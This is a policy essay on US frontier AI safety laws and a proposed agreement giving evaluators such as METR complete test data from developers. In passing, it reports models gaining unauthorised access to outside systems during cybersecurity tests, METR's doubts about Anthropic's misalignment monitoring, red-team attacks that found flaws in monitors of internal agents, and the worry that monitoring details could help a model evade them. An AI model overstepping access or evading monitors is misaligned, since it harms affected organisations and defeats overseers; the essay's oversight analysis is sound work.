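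New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration website on 10 November 2026, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. The state can act against developers that fail to register, although a spokesperson would not tell reporters how (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)).

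### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set national rules for advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a wider AI package in June 2026 and introduced its safety provisions as this bill on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing risk, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. The duties listed in the article do not include giving the government a model before release.

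Government-licensed private organisations would do the checking. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, welcomed the bill because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom also wanted officials to be able to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

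The most disputed part of the wider package would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would make the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois federal matters. Federal audits could then replace the Illinois audits before the first Illinois audit was due.

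In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. A week later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a separate Senate proposal to have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

### The case against compulsion

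Developers are divided on these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while several trade bodies opposed SB 53 or demanded changes to it. Legislators dropped the costliest requirements. According to CSIS, both California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law, in New York's case after fierce opposition.

Cost is a weak objection to the remaining requirements, because the main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue and a developer can meet the publication requirements with the model report it already writes. A stronger objection is that developers must comply with several states' laws at once, with different deadlines and paperwork. California and New York have partly addressed this problem by letting their agencies accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

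TechNet, a trade body for technology companies, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The objection is fair where a framework has no numerical thresholds, because an auditor then has little to measure a developer against. Developers could solve much of this problem by writing more precise frameworks, though that would also make violations easier to prove.

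Leaked safety data could also help attackers, so the states allow redactions and keep incident reports confidential. California also limits access to the summaries about internal use to officials who need them. Because these are summaries, a leak from a state office would reveal less than a leak from the developer, but officials also have less information to check.

Another worry is that legislators will lock in rules before anyone knows which ones work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*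 (2026) is less hopeful, arguing that the law produces only "disclosure of intent", whereas preventing a catastrophe requires verified compliance. The two views are compatible if legislators revisit the subject, but their evidence will then depend on what developers chose to test and summarise.

Parts of the laws could go out of date too. A developer might build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, and the California legislature acknowledged that such models may require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. The EU can respond faster by designating a model.

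Finally, Polinsky and Shavell argued that a duty to disclose can discourage testing. SB 53 could have this effect because it lets developers decide how much to test and allows them to be fined for breaking their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least object. The EU addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, including by trying to make it misbehave.

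## How an AI testing agreement could secure complete data

A developer and a government evaluator could agree to fuller disclosure than the American laws require, using terms that worked or would have helped in other industries:

1. The developer lists every relevant test it has run on a model, including tests it abandoned.
2. It notifies the evaluator of each new test before starting it.
3. A senior executive signs a statement of what the company is withholding and why.
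4. The evaluator keeps the data secure and uses them only for agreed purposes.
5. The evaluator has a fixed minimum time with the complete file before release.
6. The evaluator publishes who took part and whether its access was sufficient.
7. If a result is missing, the evaluator assumes that the model failed the test.
8. If a developer refuses to sign or breaks the agreement, the government can compel the data.

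The first seven terms need only two signatures, but the eighth needs a law. The nearest existing example involves a private evaluator.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In autumn 2026 it published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company had issued in August with some passages removed.

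*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company had not intended. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

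METR had much wider access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and a German version appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR's staff saw data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

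Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

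Even with this access, METR could not establish how much of the speed-up came from AI, or how far the speed-up extended to less well-defined tasks. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data. If Anthropic had stopped sharing data after the first batch, METR might have reported something different.

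On 15 October, Anthropic announced a third arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, intended to let evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details.

| Arrangement | What METR can see | What Anthropic can keep out of print |
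|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal version of the risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| November assessment | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did so |
| Employee-like access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute each redaction |

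### A list of every test

With a list of tests, an evaluator knows which results to ask for, so a developer with a bad result cannot pretend it never ran the test. Suppose an evaluator without a list thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. In Dye's model, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a developer that has a score will hide it if it is below 0.41.

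Suppose the developer has to list every test it starts, and nine in ten of those tests produce a result. If the weapons test is on the list, the chance that the developer has a score rises to 90%, and it will hide only a score below 0.24. Among developers that have a score, the share that hide it falls from 41% to 24%. A developer with a score of 0.3, for example, would hide it without the list but discloses it with the list.

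The remaining 24% can still pretend that they abandoned the test, so the list should record when and why each abandoned test stopped. If these records raised the chance to 99%, the share that stays silent would fall to 9%.

Dye's model only approximates the AI industry, because it describes a large number of firms that each make one decision. Only about half a dozen American companies develop the most capable AI models, and 24% of six is between one and two companies. With so few companies, an evaluator can't know what spread of scores to expect. But the evaluator knows each company's earlier models, and each company will submit another within months, so hiding a result could damage its reputation with the evaluator. This should make silence rarer than Dye's model predicts. However, one developer's bad result could lead to new restrictions on all of them, which should make silence more common.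 A developer can also retrain a model after a bad result and test it again, whereas a firm in Dye's model cannot change its score.

Compiling the list would take a developer a lot of work. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR. Those files contained evidence of a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used its Claude model to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

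Anthropic says it left out the fourth incident because it did not know about it. Having to assemble files for an outsider led the company to discover it, which a promise to disclose everything would not have done.

A list with 481 million entries would be too long for anyone to read, so the agreement could define a test as one set of tasks run on one version of a model, and count repeated attempts as part of the same test. The list should also cover tests by contractors, since one outside partner built all the tests that led to the four incidents.

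The list also has to record how the developer ran each test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that results can change with the order of the answers or with a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. An AI developer usually wants a test of dangerous abilities to find a small effect, whereas a drug company wants its trials to find a large one. The developer can get a small effect by putting little effort into the test. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, it will probably fail in one attempt but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The list should therefore give the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available to the model, and whether its safeguards were on.

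A developer could still leave a test off the list by calling it a debugging exercise. The evaluator could catch some omissions by comparing the list with the developer's computing logs, much as officials could check pesticide dossiers against laboratories' records.

### Notice before a test starts

An AI developer should give notice of its tests before running them, as pesticide companies must in the EU, because a developer that lists its tests afterwards can leave out the ones that went badly. But AI developers can run some tests in minutes and may repeat them every day. Waiting for an official to acknowledge each one would delay their safety research as well as their products.

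A cheaper option would be for the developer's testing software to send the evaluator a time-stamped entry whenever a listed kind of test begins. A developer could get around this by trying a small, informal version first and registering the full test only if the trial went well. To prevent that, the software would have to register small trials too.

The notice must also identify the model version, because developers keep changing models until release. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggested that a change can also make a model more dangerous. The agreement could require the developer to repeat a short, fixed set of tests on the final version, and reopen the review if the scores change by more than an agreed margin.

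### Models that only staff use

An agreement that covered only models headed for release would miss some of the strongest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up METR measured came from unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, but the internal models made the acceleration clear.

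*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes what developers should report about models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. This includes models also sold to the public, if staff use them for such work.

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model is related to public ones; its scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing it uses |
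| Use | Which tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model; whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses the company bans; roughly how many employees have access; how it responds to worrying behaviour |

These disclosures could reveal research plans to competitors, who might then speed up their own work. Details of the monitoring could also help attackers or the model itself evade it. The paper proposes publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted outsiders. It suggests reporting test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It acknowledges that confidentiality cannot protect the developer if the regulator dislikes what it learns.

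Outsiders can find problems that developers have missed. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. The researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

A developer could avoid this part of the agreement by describing a model as an experiment that nobody relies on. The evaluator could check this claim by interviewing staff privately, which METR has asked developers to allow.

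### A signed statement of what is missing

A signed statement that the file is complete except for listed items would make any hidden omission a false statement, which is much easier to punish. IQWiG's demand for a complete list of trials and the EPA's certified audit reports are precedents.

For each withheld item, the statement should give its type, the model it concerns, the reason for withholding it, and whether it would make the model look more or less dangerous. METR's published table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss is a good basis for such a statement. METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

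An agreement could let a few of the evaluator's staff read the withheld material without copying it. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out.

The main drawback for the developer is legal risk to the person who signs. A company could try to reduce that risk with vague wording such as "certain commercially sensitive results", so the agreement should rule such wording out. It could also choose a signatory who knows little, as Cruise did by accident when it left its crash report to a paralegal. The signatory should therefore be the executive in charge of the tests, who should have to ask each testing team in writing whether anything is missing.

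### Secure handling and limits on use

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

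An evaluator is less exposed if the data stay on the developer's systems. METR's six embedded staff use Anthropic's hardware and offices. But the developer may be able to see what the evaluators are looking at and can end their access. It could also cite security to impose impractical conditions, such as limiting evaluators to a few hours in a reading room. The agreement should specify the working conditions as well as the security rules.

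Limits on how the government uses the data are harder to agree on. A government can promise not to pass data to competitors and not to fine a developer for an honest mistake it reports. But it should not promise to ignore evidence that a model is about to cause serious harm. Since the export controls on Anthropic's models, developers know what a bad finding could lead to. The agreement should state in advance which findings the evaluator must pass to other agencies.

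A broad promise of protection is better suited to incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, recommends a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, with compulsory disclosure for severe incidents. Outside evaluators may need protection too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for them as a way to learn more than developers disclose themselves.

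The agreement also has to deal with other governments. Since Washington's request to keep new models from AISI, an evaluator can no longer assume that the developer chose to withhold a missing model. Each agreement could let the developer give the same file to named allied evaluators. A government that wanted to stop this would have to change the agreement openly.

### Enough time to review the file

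A developer could give officials the full 30 days that the American framework allows but hand over the model on the first day and the list of tests on the 25th, leaving officials five days to compare the two. The review period should therefore start when the last required item arrives.

Delay hurts a company whose competitors release new models every few months, so the minimum testing period has to be short, perhaps three weeks. That is too short for a review like METR's of the July models, which took 11 weeks. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the risk report covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer models.

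The agreement could combine a short check before each release with continuous access to the developer's records. Evaluators who already knew how a company tested its models would need less time to understand a new file. The developer would also find it harder to overwhelm them with documents, which is the easiest way to waste a fixed review period without withholding anything.

### A public note on participation and access

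After each release, the evaluator should publish a short note stating who took part, which versions it tested, how long it had access to them, and whether it received everything it asked for. The note would put pressure on developers that don't take part, and publishing it after release protects the developer's product plans.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is close to this. It names the four participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also confirms that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The participants were easy to compare with the rest of the industry because so few companies develop the strongest models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the six signatories of the White House Accord as the same four companies, Nvidia and xAI.

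Developers may be more willing to let outside reviewers visit than to let them publish their findings. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings, but evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers still need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

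To avoid losing access, an evaluator might also describe poor access as sufficient. That would be harder if the note had to list each request and whether the developer met it, instead of giving an overall verdict.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for much more than a note. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for the public to rely on experts' private judgement. METR wrote that its November redactions left the public more dependent on its judgement than was ideal. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors go faster is a reasonable argument for withholding details of training methods, but a weaker one for hiding which tests a developer ran or whether an evaluator saw the results.

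### A stated consequence for gaps

If the agreement states no consequence for missing data, a developer can leave gaps and wait to see whether anyone objects. The simplest rule is for the evaluator to treat a missing result as a failed test. If a developer did not supply its results on biological weapons, for example, the evaluator would assume the model could help someone make one. It would then advise the government and customers to use the model only with the safeguards such a model needs.

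Like IQWiG's first verdict on reboxetine, this is a judgement about the evidence and not a finding that the model is dangerous. Similarly, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from earlier in 2026, said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

The rule is most expensive for a developer that has not run a test and would have to pay for it. This expense is easier to justify for a handful of rich companies than for small chemical firms, and the evaluator could run some of the tests itself. A model's cautious rating should end as soon as the missing result arrives.

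A bad rating needs to affect sales. If customers did not care about it, a developer might accept it, as the maker of cobicistat accepted a finding of no added benefit in Germany. Government departments could refuse to buy models with unexplained gaps. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require tests of AI systems and use the scores to set premiums, which would make a missing score expensive for the businesses that use a model. Neither method would have much effect on models that developers use only internally.

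### A power to compel the data

A developer can leave a voluntary agreement when it has most to hide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close socially to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but developers let it use their models for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

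A government evaluator would avoid some of these conflicts, but a developer could refuse it access just as easily under a purely voluntary agreement. A reserve power would fix that by letting the evaluator follow an unanswered or incomplete request with a binding one, as the European Commission can. The binding request should cover the list of tests, existing results and access to the model, and should apply even to developers that never signed the agreement.

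The power to require data has to be in place before anyone needs it, unlike the NRC's abandoned draft rule on equipment data. A legislature could create the power immediately and let officials suspend it for developers that keep to their agreements, which would also reward developers for signing.

Developers would no longer be free to withdraw, and they might fear that officials would use the power to demand data for political ends. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would limit that risk. At least one developer, Anthropic, has accepted a stronger power in principle. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Amodei wrote that in June he had publicly supported giving the government the power to block model releases. Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to make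 blocking releases very difficult. A power to demand data should be easier to agree on, since it does not in itself stop a product.

A national regulator has limited power over foreign developers. Britain could give AISI a legal right to test models, but if British and American demands conflicted, an American developer would probably obey the US government, which could shut down its main business. Britain could more easily make disclosure a condition of selling a model there. A developer could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, so this would work best if the EU and countries with other large markets required the same data.
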